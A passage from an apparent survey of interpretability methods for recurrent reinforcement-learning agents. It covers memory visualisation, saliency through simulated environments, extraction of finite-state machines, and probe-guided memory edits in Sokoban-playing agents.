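A researcher can also look at the memory vector at each step of an episode, without calculating gradients. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) is a visual tool that draws the memory as a heat map, with one row for each number in the vector and one column for each step. Below the map, it plots facts from the simulator on the same timeline, such as the agent's health and whether an item is in view. Users can replay the episode, select an interval, and sort the rows by how much they change during it.

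The agent in the main evaluation had a GRU with a memory of 128 numbers and played the first-person game Doom. It had to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere, in that order. Picking up an item out of order killed it. The agent saw only what was in front of it, so it had to remember its progress.

Jaunet and colleagues considered displaying gradients, which would link each action to the memory behind it. They displayed the stored values instead, because they wanted to show the whole episode and because an earlier study of text models had found patterns that lasted longer than the range of the gradient signal. This choice helps with a latch, whose gradient is blank but whose row on a heat map would turn orange at the sign and stay orange until the junction.

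Three experts in reinforcement learning each explored the agent's memory for 35 minutes after a 10-minute demonstration. One found two numbers that changed around the time the agent picked up the health pack and kept their new values until the end of the episode. He interpreted them as flags indicating that the agent should look for the sphere next. But they became active four steps before the pickup, so they may also have tracked the agent's approach to the health pack.

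Another expert found a number that was shown in blue until the green armour came into view and in orange afterwards, and he thought it recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. In other episodes, he found that the number was near zero when the episode began with no armour in view. He revised his interpretation twice, first to having seen any armour and then to include having picked up the green armour. If he had looked at only one episode, he would have kept his first explanation.

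The experts concluded that the agent stored which items it had collected but not where it had seen the others, partly because it entered the same dead end twice and both times turned right until it got out. This is weak evidence about what the agent stored, because its memory might have recorded the dead end without affecting its route.

With 128 rows, a user is also likely to find one that changes near any given event by coincidence. Because the heat map displays each number separately, the user can also miss a quantity that is spread over many of them. Jaunet and colleagues accept that their tool can't confirm or refute what its users find. They describe the findings as hints for hypotheses that researchers can test by other means, which would include direct edits to the memory.

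The evaluation of DRLViz was favourable but involved only three experts. All three named a two-dimensional map of similar memory vectors as the most useful view. They found the zoom on selected rows unintuitive, and two had trouble understanding some of the sorting options. One of the three had designed the agent and the task and helped build the tool. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that people understand an agent better with DRLViz than with a video of its play.

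The tool's sorting by activation is based on the assumption that numbers with large values are probably important. Jaunet and colleagues tested this on an agent with 512 memory numbers in an easier Doom task. They kept the half with the highest activation and set the rest to zero. The agent survived for 494 steps on average, compared with 504 with its full memory, and collected about as many health packs. At least half the numbers were therefore unnecessary for this task. To show that activation identifies the necessary ones, the researchers would also need to show that the agent does worse with a random half.

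### Influence that passes through the environment

Every gradient so far was computed through the agent's memory, from one step to the next, with later observations held fixed. But an agent's actions affect what it sees. In the wide T-maze of Déletang and colleagues, the agent without memory used whichever wall was nearest as a record of the cue. The cue decided almost every turn, yet the gradient of the agent's final action with respect to the cue is exactly zero, because the agent has no memory vector to carry the cue forward.

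A complete gradient has to include this route. For two steps, it is

dy₂/do₁ = ∂y₂/∂h₂ × [∂h₂/∂h₁ + (∂h₂/∂a₁ + ∂h₂/∂o₂ × ∂o₂/∂a₁) × ∂a₁/∂h₁] × ∂h₁/∂o₁

The first term in the square brackets is the route through memory. The second, ∂h₂/∂a₁, appears because the agent's memory update also receives its last action. The third contains ∂o₂/∂a₁, the change in the next observation when the action changes. A game program returns the next image but not this derivative. The choice of action is another obstacle because the agent picks one of several discrete actions, and a tiny change in its memory usually leaves that choice unchanged.

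*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a second reinforcement learning process to find the features that matter to an agent's rewards, because no gradient leads from actions to rewards.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft, proposes replacing the environment with a neural network. The researchers trained an LSTM with 1,024 units to imitate CoinRun while a trained agent with fixed weights played inside it. Neural networks are differentiable, so they could follow gradients backwards through the agent and its simulated world. They also passed gradients through the step that selects an action.

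In one example, the agent jumped over a buzzsaw at the twentieth step. The saliency map attributed the jump to the saw in the immediately preceding frames and to a direction in the agent's memory that responded to saws. A direction here is a weighted combination of the memory's numbers, most of which had been hard to interpret individually. The draft reports that the agent jumped onto saws more often after an edit swapped this direction with the one for harmless boxes, but it leaves the space for the statistics blank.

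The approach needs a good simulator, and even CoinRun was difficult to simulate. The researchers replaced the game's backgrounds with black, and their simulated game sometimes continued after the player had reached the coin. A more complex game, CaveFlyer, seemed too difficult for a network of that size to simulate. The simulated agent always took its most probable action, so the method did not cover less likely behaviour.

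A simulator that produces realistic images can still have gradients that differ from the game's, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different slopes. Small differences, such as whether the agent lands on a saw or just misses it, can also change the outcome abruptly, so a gradient can be close to zero on both sides of the boundary, as it is for the latch. And because the simulator is a recurrent network, tracing influence over many steps adds another long product of Jacobians.

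With a simulator that can rewind, like the one Déletang and colleagues used, a researcher can change the cue and rerun the environment instead of using gradients. This measures the cue's whole effect on the final turn, through both the agent's memory and its position. Each change requires a new run, however, whereas a single backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel of every earlier frame. Saliency can therefore help narrow down which observations to test this way, although it may miss a latched cue.

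## Turning the memory into a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine describes an agent's whole policy, whereas a probe recovers one quantity from the memory vector and a saliency map covers one action. The machine lists the memory states the agent can be in, what the agent does in each, and which observations move it from one state to another. If a trained agent's memory takes only a few meaningfully different values, the machine can replace the network.

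A Moore machine is a finite-state machine in which every state has an output, here an action. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, and a finite set of observations. A transition function gives the next state for each pair of state and observation. The T-maze policy looks like this as a Moore machine, with a dash for observations that never occur in a state:

| State | Action | Sees Up | Sees Down | Sees Corridor | Sees Junction |
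|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | Walk-U | Walk-D | – | – |
| Walk-U | forward | – | – | Walk-U | Turn-U |
| Walk-D | forward | – | – | Walk-D | Turn-D |
| Turn-U | up | – | – | – | – |
| Turn-D | down | – | – | – | – |

The sign puts the agent in state Walk-U or Walk-D, where it stays until the junction. The policy stores only one bit, but walking and turning need separate states because each state here has only one action. In a Mealy machine, the action depends on both the state and the current observation, so two states are enough.

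The table connects memory to later behaviour by giving the turn that will follow each walking state. A trained network doesn't come with such a table, so researchers have to extract one.

### Quantized bottleneck insertion

Much of the later work builds on a method from Koul, Fern and Greydanus's *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018). They run the trained agent and record its memory vector at every step, along with the features its first layers compute from the observation.

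They then train two autoencoders, one for the memory vectors and one for the features. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. In a quantized bottleneck network, each number in the code must be −1, 0 or 1:

b(x) = D(round(E(x)))

Here E is the encoder and D is the decoder. Encoders often end in the function tanh, but it is steep around zero, so training rarely settles on the value 0. Koul and colleagues replaced it with

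φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

The slope of this function at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so a wider range of inputs rounds to 0. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the training signal. The researchers therefore leave the rounding out when they compute gradients, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator.

Next, they insert both autoencoders into the agent. The features pass through one on their way to the recurrent layer, and the memory vector passes through the other between steps. With perfect reconstruction, the agent would behave exactly as before. But the memory it carries between steps now has to fit into a discrete code, so the network is a finite-state machine. If reconstruction errors make the agent play worse, the researchers fine-tune the modified network to match the original agent's action probabilities.

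A code of 64 three-valued numbers has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the agent visits very few of them. The researchers run the altered network again and record each distinct memory code as a state, each distinct feature code as an observation, and each transition they see. A standard minimisation algorithm then merges states. Two states can merge if they have the same action and no observation leads them to states that have to stay separate. The algorithm also merges observations with identical effects.

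Earlier methods clustered a network's memory vectors and built a separate machine to approximate the network. Bottleneck insertion puts the discrete codes inside a network that can play the game, so comparing its score with the original agent's is one measure of what was lost by making the memory discrete.

### Tests with a known answer

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In their Mode Counter environments, a hidden mode takes one of four values, and the agent has to choose the matching action at every step. In the Amnesia version, each observation reveals the current mode. In Blind, the observations are uninformative and the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the observation reveals the mode only when a new one begins, so the agent has to remember it and count steps until the next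 one.

The agents had GRU memories of eight numbers and learned by imitating the optimal policy. The researchers tried four combinations of code sizes on each task. In 11 of the 12 cases, they recovered the smallest correct machine, with four states for Amnesia and ten each for Blind and Tracker. The exception was a Tracker agent with the shortest codes, whose machine had 50 states and 98 percent accuracy. This agent still played perfectly with either autoencoder inserted alone, so the failure came from their combined errors.

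The machines also showed what kind of memory each policy needed. The Blind machine had a single observation symbol, so nothing the agent saw could affect its actions. In the Amnesia machine, each observation led to the same next state regardless of the current state, so the past had no effect on the agent's actions.

The Tracker machines had between 23 and 91 states before minimisation. Their codes therefore separated histories that the policy treated alike, much as Kuo and colleagues suspected LSTMs of doing. With 16-number codes, the method recovered the known minimal machine for six of the seven Tomita grammars, which are small formal languages that researchers use to test extraction.

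### Six Atari games

Nobody knew what the machines for the Atari games should look like. The Atari agents had GRU memories of 32 numbers and were trained with reinforcement learning. The table lists the best-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest one if several tied.

| Game | Original score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
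| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

The Pong machine plays a perfect game with one state for each of its three actions. As in Amnesia, each observation leads to the same state whatever the current state is, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy was purely reactive. The Bowling and Freeway machines, like the one for Blind, have only one observation symbol. Their policies are open-loop, which means they play a fixed sequence of actions and ignore what they observe. The Freeway agent always moves up. The Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching it play.

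The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the discretised agent did not press it, and the game timed out. An extracted machine can therefore describe ordinary play well and still be wrong about rare but important situations.

### States that minimisation merges

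Minimisation can also make a correct machine harder to understand. In the T-maze table, Start has no action of its own and has entries only where Walk-U has dashes, so the algorithm can merge the two states. The resulting machine begins in Walk-U and moves to Walk-D only if the sign reads Down. It plays every possible episode correctly, but it uses the same state for an agent that has read an Up sign and one that has not read a sign at all. It therefore describes an agent that goes up by default instead of one that remembers which sign it saw.

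Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the same problem in machines for Atari games. In one minimised Pong machine, four frames that look different to a person led to the same state. The researchers therefore studied the machines before minimisation and looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation.

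To make these large machines readable, they simplified the drawings without changing the machines:

- One arrow, marked with a length, replaces a sequence of states without branches.
- A loop that the agent always runs through a fixed number of times becomes a plain sequence.
- Several observations that connect the same two states share one arrow.
- One arrow can also cover the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect.

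One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points.

To find out what drives the choice at a decision point, the researchers take two observations, o₁ and o₂, that lead to different branches and compare them with integrated gradients. This method usually compares an image with a blank baseline, but their version, called differential attention, uses o₂ as the baseline. For each feature whose code differs between the two observations, the method divides the difference f(o₁) − f(o₂) among the pixels, where f is the feature's value before rounding. Averaging the absolute values of these shares over the features gives a map of the pixels that separate the branches.

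In the Pong machine examined most closely, one decision point came up once per round and led to one of three loops. The frames on either side of the choice were almost identical, and the map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The agent was responding to a very slight difference in where the ball started in odd and even rounds, but a person could easily take the map to mean that the agent was aiming.

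### Pruning branches

Danesh and colleagues then tested whether such choices mattered. In functional pruning, they removed one branch of a decision point at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most used branch instead. If the score stayed within a set tolerance, they left the branch out. The table shows one machine for each of several tasks.

| Task | States | Decision points | Score | Decision points after pruning | Score after pruning | States if minimised | Score if minimised |
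|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 4 | 60 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 2,580 | 0 | 2,580 | 16 | 2,580 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 500 | 2 | 500 | 3 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 204.9 | 230 | 197.3 | 19 | 147 |

In all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. The choice between loops in Pong was therefore unnecessary. Pruning gave the same result for agents trained with a stronger algorithm, R2D2, including a Seaquest agent that scored about 381,000.

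Observations mattered in the control tasks, which start from random positions. The pruned CartPole machine switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. The Lunar Lander machine kept most of its decision points. Minimising it cut the score from 204.9 to 147, although exact minimisation should not change a policy. The score probably fell because random starts lead to pairs of state and observation that are missing from the table, and the merged machine handles these badly. The Atari games were deterministic, so each test repeated transitions already in the table.

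Pruning shows whether the score depends on a choice, but an agent can make choices that don't affect its score. The original Seaquest machine acted on its observations at 46 decision points, and the pruned machine is a different policy that gets the same score. The unpruned machine therefore better describes what the agent does with its memory.

### Two readings of Pong

The Pong machine with 383 states has no decision points. It plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what is on the screen, so only the time step matters. After minimisation, however, the same machine has three states, all of them decision points, and 12 observation symbols. It then looks like the machine that Koul and colleagues described as purely reactive, meaning that its actions depend only on the current frame.

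Both readings fit because the game was deterministic. If the agent also always takes its highest-rated action, every game is the same, and there is only one history to explain. Suppose it lasted four steps:

| Step | Frame | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | up |
| 2 | B | up |
| 3 | C | down |
| 4 | D | stay |

An agent could produce these actions by playing "up, up, down, stay" from memory. It could also have no memory and follow the rule that A and B mean up, C means down and D means stay. Frames and steps correspond one to one in this game, so the two policies always choose the same actions.

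This also explains how a policy without memory can play perfect Pong from single frames, which don't show where the ball is heading. If the ball moves the same way every time a particular frame appears, the agent doesn't need to see its direction.

An experimenter could separate the two readings by showing the agent frame C at the first step. An agent that follows the frame would move down, and one that follows the clock would move up. The recorded transitions can't settle this, because C never appeared at the first step. The minimised machine may still predict an action there, but only because the algorithm can fill in missing transitions in whatever way reduces the number of states.

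More than one description can therefore be faithful to everything an agent did. Agents with re-encoded memories can produce the same behaviour from different memory vectors. In Pong, the same recorded behaviour can support opposite conclusions about whether the agent needs memory.

The ten tasks in the study by Danesh and colleagues don't establish how well extraction finds an agent's memory of a cue. The Atari games always run the same way, and the control tasks give agents both positions and velocities, so no agent had to remember something that varied between episodes and was no longer visible. Tracker is a better test of such memory, but its agents were tiny and learned by imitation.

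### Continuous control

A robot's actions are also continuous, so they need a discrete code too. In *A2*, Lu and Liu (2019) extracted a machine from a GRU agent that holds a simulated underwater platform in place. The water pushes the platform in waves that, at their peak, are 30 to 50 percent stronger than the thrusters. The waves' strength and timing change from episode to episode, so the agent has to infer the pattern from its history.

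With discrete codes for observations, actions and memory, the agent earned about 12 percent less reward. Over 400 episodes it visited 16,931 distinct memory codes. Minimisation reduced these to 114 states (an earlier passage in the paper gives 91). That was still too many to interpret, so Lu and Liu kept only the states that appeared in at least 17 of 20 episodes.

Six states remained: the starting state and five in which the platform pushed at full thrust in some direction. In 14 of the 20 episodes, the agent settled into a cycle among these states, in time with the waves. The reduced machine gives a readable outline of the strategy, but it leaves out the states in between, so it can't predict the agent's next action at most steps. Lu and Liu write that they still cannot fully understand the network.

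### Extraction by queries

A table of recorded transitions covers only what the agent encountered, whereas query-based methods choose which input sequences to try. Most build on the L* algorithm, which learns a machine by asking a teacher two types of question. A membership query asks for the output after a particular sequence of inputs. An equivalence query proposes a complete machine and asks for a counterexample if it is wrong.

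L* keeps a table with a row for each sequence tried so far and a column for each possible continuation. Sequences with identical rows count as the same state. In the T-maze, "Up" and "Up, Corridor" would have identical rows, because the agent acts the same way after both, whatever comes next. "Up" and "Down" would differ in the column for Junction.

A neural network can answer membership queries by processing the sequence, but nobody can check a proposed machine against it on every possible input. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) describes a workaround that Weiss and colleagues developed for recurrent networks. It divides the space of memory vectors into regions and treats each region as a state of a second machine. When the two machines differ on an input, either the network's output provides a counterexample to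 the proposed machine or a region has to be split. This links the final machine's states to regions of the memory space as well as to the network's behaviour.

Adriaensen and Maene extended the method from machines that accept or reject a sequence to Moore machines. They tested it on transformers trained on formal languages, not on reinforcement learning agents. They recovered the target machine in all three runs for five of the seven languages, and in two of the three runs for a sixth. When a transformer had not learned a rule that held for longer sequences, the search could run out of time and return a large machine.

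Game-playing agents are harder to query because they receive images instead of symbols from a short list, and many sequences of images could never occur in the game. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) adapts L* to robot demonstrations by loosening the test for whether a new history matches a known state. The history matches if its vector in a recurrent network is close enough to the centre of an existing group. The result is a Mealy machine with probabilistic transitions.

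### Machines that can be verified

Recent work often extracts machines to prove something about them. Combining a finite-state controller with a known environment gives a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Software can compute the chain's expected reward, whereas researchers generally have to estimate a recurrent policy's reward from simulations. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) and *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) use bottleneck insertion to extract controllers for this kind of analysis.

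Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the number of possible codes grows exponentially with their length, that the method allows no random memory updates, and that the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients. They instead train a second network to imitate the agent's actions. Its memory can hold only one of N values, and the user chooses N.

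The extracted controllers had three memory states on seven benchmark problems and performed nearly as well as the original policies. In a drone task with about 520,000 world states, the recurrent policy reached its goal with an estimated probability of 0.61, and the extracted controller reached it with a computed probability of 0.58. The computed probability is a guarantee only for the controller. The extraction treats the agent as a black box, so the three states need not correspond to anything in its memory vector. This doesn't matter if the controller will be deployed in the agent's place, but it means the controller doesn't explain the agent.

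In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) used imitation learning to train small controllers to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited grid. To extract a finite-state machine from a controller's memory, they link memory vectors within a distance ε of each other and treat each linked group as a state. If the resulting machine is inconsistent, they halve ε and start again. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats memory vectors within a small distance of each other as one state.

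GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, generated proofs that the extracted machines correctly add and multiply numbers of any length, and the researchers checked the proofs. Extending the proofs to the networks requires assuming that further runs would never change the extracted machine. In one example, the machine stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

More testing can't replace the assumption in general. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute an input length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. They also built a 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the correct 11-state one on every input of the lengths used in training, but stops too early on longer ones. Machines with different numbers of states can also carry out the same algorithm,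 so the size of an extracted machine is, by itself, weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

### Too many states

A finite-state machine suits a memory that holds flags or short counters better than one that holds graded quantities. In the T-maze with ten unreliable signs, a machine that stores the running sum needs 21 walking states, one for each possible lead, from ten signs for Down to ten signs for Up. An agent that estimates its position on a mountainside from noisy readings may need a different belief after almost every history, and any small machine would have to round those beliefs.

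Hudák and colleagues measured how much such rounding reduces performance in tasks where a single policy must work in many versions of an environment. In one obstacle-avoidance task, the gap between the agent and the extracted controller grew as the agent improved. When they let the imitating network store continuous values instead of discrete ones, it matched the agent, so the gap came from the limit on memory and not from poor training.

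Random environments are the hardest case. When Danesh and colleagues tried stochastic versions of the Atari games, the machines from different episodes shared some states, but most of each machine's states appeared in only one episode. Better codes or reductions might reveal a simpler structure. The researchers also suggest that the agents may really work this way, storing many nearly fixed action sequences and following whichever best matches what they see. If so, a small machine would be an inaccurate description of the agent even if it scored just as well.

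## Changing the memory and watching behaviour

A probe can read the road sign from a T-maze agent's memory vector even if the agent never uses the numbers the probe reads. To test whether the agent uses them, an experimenter can change them just before the junction. If the agent then turns the other way, and other changes of the same size don't have this effect, the turn depends on the stored sign.

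Conrad and colleagues replaced a drone agent's whole memory vector, so they could show that memory mattered but not which part of it. To test one quantity, the experimenter has to change it and as little else as possible.

### The smallest edit that changes a probe's answer

A linear probe suggests which way to move the memory vector. Let p be the probe's weights for one answer, such as Down. Leaving out the constant, the probe's score for that answer is the weighted sum h·p. Suppose the experimenter wants this score to be at least α. Many memory vectors would do, and the one closest to h is

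h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) ÷ ‖p‖²

Here ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The edit moves h along p because no other direction raises the score as much over the same distance. If the score already reaches α, the edit changes nothing.

If a memory holds two numbers, h = (2, −1), and a probe has weights p = (3, 4), the probe's score is 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2. To raise the score to 12, the edit has to increase it by 10. Since ‖p‖² = 25, the edit adds 10/25 = 0.4 times p, or (1.2, 1.6), to the memory. The new memory is (3.2, 0.6), and its score is 9.6 + 2.4 = 12.

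The edit doesn't change anything the agent stores at right angles to p. For example, 4h₁ − 3h₂ is 11 both before and after the edit. If the agent's turn depended only on that quantity, no value of α could change the turn, even though the probe's answer would change every time. Evidence that the edit worked must therefore come from the agent's behaviour, not from the probe's new answer.

A cruder edit adds p itself, which in the example gives (5, 3) and a score of 27. This edit raises the score by 25 whatever the score was before, so it can overshoot or fall short depending on the situation.

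### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Two research groups have made such edits in agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban. The player walks around an 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The whole board is visible, so a memoryless policy could in theory play perfectly. Memory helps because working out a solution takes a lot of computation, which a recurrent agent can spread over several steps by keeping partial results in its memory vector. The researchers therefore looked in the agent's memory for its own future moves, rather than for facts that were no longer in view.

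Both groups studied the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer keeps 32 cell values for every square and updates them using the values at that square and the eight squares around it. The agents in these studies have three such layers and make three passes, called ticks, through all of them before each move. They learned from reward alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure.

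### Future moves stored square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that the agent stores its plans on this grid. They defined two quantities for each square:

- Agent Approach Direction is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square.
- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

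Each quantity can be up, down, left, right or never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill in the correct values only after an episode had ended.

Their simplest probes received only the 32 cell values for one square in one layer. Because the agent never revisits most squares, a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of true "up" squares that it finds:

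F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of this score over the five answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the observation of the square.

| Macro F1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box Push Direction | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

This comparison favours the memory because the observation of one square shows only what is on it, while the memory at that square also reflects other parts of the board. When both kinds of probe covered a block of 3 by 3 squares, the observation scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52, still far below the memory scores of about 0.9 for the agent's moves and 0.94 for the boxes.

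Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of future actions. Probes given a whole layer predicted these actions only slightly better than probes given the observation. The decodable plan looks more like a set of directions attached to locations than a list of moves.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent follows these arrows, the researchers drew levels with a short and a long solution. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can take a short or a long path to the boxes. In Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one of the boxes to a target by a short or a long route. The researchers made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. When its memory is not changed, the agent takes the short option.

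They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory at the squares along the short route, and repeated this at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction of the route's first move until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar size.

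| Levels | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut | random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut | from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut | random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random vectors is necessary because some disturbances apparently keep the agent off the short route regardless of what they represent. Random vectors sent the agent the long way in up to a third of cases, and their success varied widely between sets. The trained vectors did much better in most cases, though their lead was smaller for boxes in layer 1.

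Bush and colleagues also show examples of the decoded plan after an edit. The edit directly changes the arrows on the edited squares, but in these examples the arrows on untouched squares changed too, so that the plan followed the long route. This suggests that the agent built a new plan around the edit, although a few examples can't show how often that happened.

Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones also lowered the success rate. When the researchers left out the "never" edits along the short route, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's own path than for the boxes.

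In another 200 levels, the edits helped the agent. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. Without the edits, the agent does this every time and solves none of the levels. Adding a single arrow, either for the agent to step into the corridor or for the box to move out of the way, let it solve some of them. General damage to the memory is less likely to explain this change, because the agent played better.

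In layer 2, the arrow for the agent worked very well, but the arrow for the box did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. A researcher who had tried the box arrow only in layer 2 might have concluded that the agent didn't use it.

### Prediction and use compared

The shortcut levels are simple, and each offers a ready-made alternative. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024, revised 2025), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested edits on difficult levels from a standard collection. They used the formula for the smallest edit, and when they raised the score for one direction, they also set the scores for the others to zero. They tried several values of α for each probe and kept the one with the largest effect.

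They trained probes for the two directions and for two simpler quantities: which box the agent will push next and which target it will fill next. For each, they measured how well the probe predicted the future and how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

| Probe | F1 | Edit works, average | Edit works, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
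| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe has a slightly higher F1 score than the agent-direction probe and one not much lower than the box-direction probe. Yet edits to box directions worked nine times as often as edits to the next box. A reader who saw only the F1 scores would expect the agent to rely on both box directions and the next box.

One possible reason is that the next box follows from the rest of the plan. If the agent has stored a route for every box, a probe may be able to decode which box comes first from those routes, even if the agent has no separate number that determines this. Changing the probe's answer would then leave the routes and the agent's moves unchanged.

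Even the box-direction edits failed about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that the agent tended to resist pushes that would trap a box, for example against a wall that the box would later have to leave. Their best-case measure therefore counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without trapping the box. But three independent attempts that each work 49.3 percent of the time would produce at least one success in 87 percent of cases. The rise from 49.3 to 82.5 percent under this measure therefore doesn't by itself show that trapped boxes explain the failures. The same calculation nearly reproduces the best-case figures in the other three rows.

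The two studies' results also seem to conflict on the agent's own path. Edits to it worked over 90 percent of the time in the Agent-Shortcut levels and 7.1 percent of the time here. Differences between the levels may explain much of this gap. Taufeeque and colleagues found that agent-direction edits controlled the agent in a small level with two equally good paths to a single box. The agent seems to decide mainly where the boxes should go, and its own arrows matter when that leaves more than one way to walk, as in the Agent-Shortcut levels. The edits also differed, because Bush and colleagues changed every square along the short route, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent, box or target currently was.

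### Extra time to think

If the agent builds its plan in memory, extra time should improve the plan even when the board doesn't change. The researchers tested this with thinking steps, in which the agent receives the same observation again and its chosen action has no effect. Any difference in its later moves must come from its memory vector.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percent. More than 16 steps lowered it slightly. The decoded plans also grew longer and more accurate during the extra steps. On levels that the agent could solve only with thinking steps, without them it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, often closing off a route it needed later.

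Bush and colleagues varied how far ahead the agent had to look by changing the length of a corridor that an early push could block. With a two-square corridor, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two steps with ten-square corridors and three with fourteen-square corridors. In the decoded plans, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent dropped the bad push once the path reached the entrance. The studies differ on whether this amounts to a search through alternative plans.

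Comparing the DRC with a network that has no memory helps to separate representing a plan from improving it over time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a deep network with no recurrent part, on the same game. A probe predicted the ResNet's future box moves with an F1 of 84.5, close to the DRC's score, so an agent doesn't need memory to represent a long plan. But the ResNet computes its plan afresh from each observation, and its plans did not improve from step to step, as the DRC's did. The DRC also solved more of the medium levels, 76.6 percent against 59.4 percent, with fewer than half as many weights.

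### Pacing

Without forced thinking steps, the DRC agent sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that it does this to give itself time to finish its plan. An explanation based on the board alone would miss this reason. The loop would look like a mistake, because each move lowers the reward by 0.1 and the board ends up unchanged.

They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared the decoded plans during loops with plans at the same time steps in other episodes. The plan was worse at the start of a loop, with an F1 of 51 against 68, but it then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops. This fits the proposal, but the plan could also have improved faster because a poor plan has more room to improve.

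The interventions are more convincing. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early loops. The researchers also waited until the agent was about to start a loop, then replaced the loop with an equal number of thinking steps. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. In those levels, the extra memory updates were enough, and the walking made little difference.

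They also trained new agents that could choose to wait. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more often these agents waited instead of walking in loops, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same. This suggests that agents walk in most loops to gain time. Some loops may still be accidents, because not all of them disappeared when the agents could wait instead.

### A decodable belief that did not steer

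Nearly the same method failed in a small experiment with two agents. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a personal research post from 2026, describes a grid in which each agent has to reach a goal at the end of one of three corridors. The agents lose reward if they enter a narrow passage together. Neither knows the other's goal, so each has to infer it from the other's movements. Both agents use a modified version of the DRC.

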